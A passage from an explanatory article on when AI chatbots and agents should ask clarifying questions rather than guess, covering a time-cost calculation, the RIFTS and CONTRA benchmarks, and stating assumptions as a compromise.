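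Poor ability to detect ambiguity explains the near-random choices of the small Llama 2 model better than it explains the behaviour of current agents. A model with only that problem should still ask some questions, both useful and unnecessary. Gemini 3 Flash asked none in 100 sessions, which looks more like a learned habit. GPT-3.5's badly timed questions suggest that ability matters more once a model starts asking.

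### When it is better to answer at once

Asking a clarifying question also takes up the user's time. Suppose the user needs 10 seconds to answer it, and 30 seconds to notice and correct a wrong guess. Guessing then takes less time on average if the chance of misreading the request is below one in three. If a wrong guess wastes an hour, asking is worthwhile when that chance is above about 0.3%. It can therefore make sense for a chatbot to guess and an agent to ask, even when both are equally likely to misread the request.

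Some tests penalise reasonable answers. Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues built a benchmark called RIFTS from 1,740 opening messages in the ChatGPT logs, using their prediction model to select requests that should need a question. On those requests, models took the expected step only about 2% of the time. One of the requests is "What causes tailbone pain?", and many people would rather see a list of common causes before answering questions about themselves. The researchers also warn that models that ask more questions may lead people to reveal sensitive information.

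Other tests count unnecessary questions. *CONTRA* (2026) uses 419 incomplete programming tasks and 80 complete ones, and a model's precision score falls when it asks about a task that needs no clarification.

Stating the assumption is often a good compromise. If the model gives a flight time and adds "assuming you mean San Jose in California", most travellers get their answer immediately and the others know what to correct. Without the note, a traveller bound for Costa Rica might plan around the wrong time. This approach works only if the model properly revises its answer when the user corrects it, which the models in Laban and Hayashi's study often failed to do. It would also probably earn no credit on the RIFTS requests that call for clarification, where a model scores only by asking.
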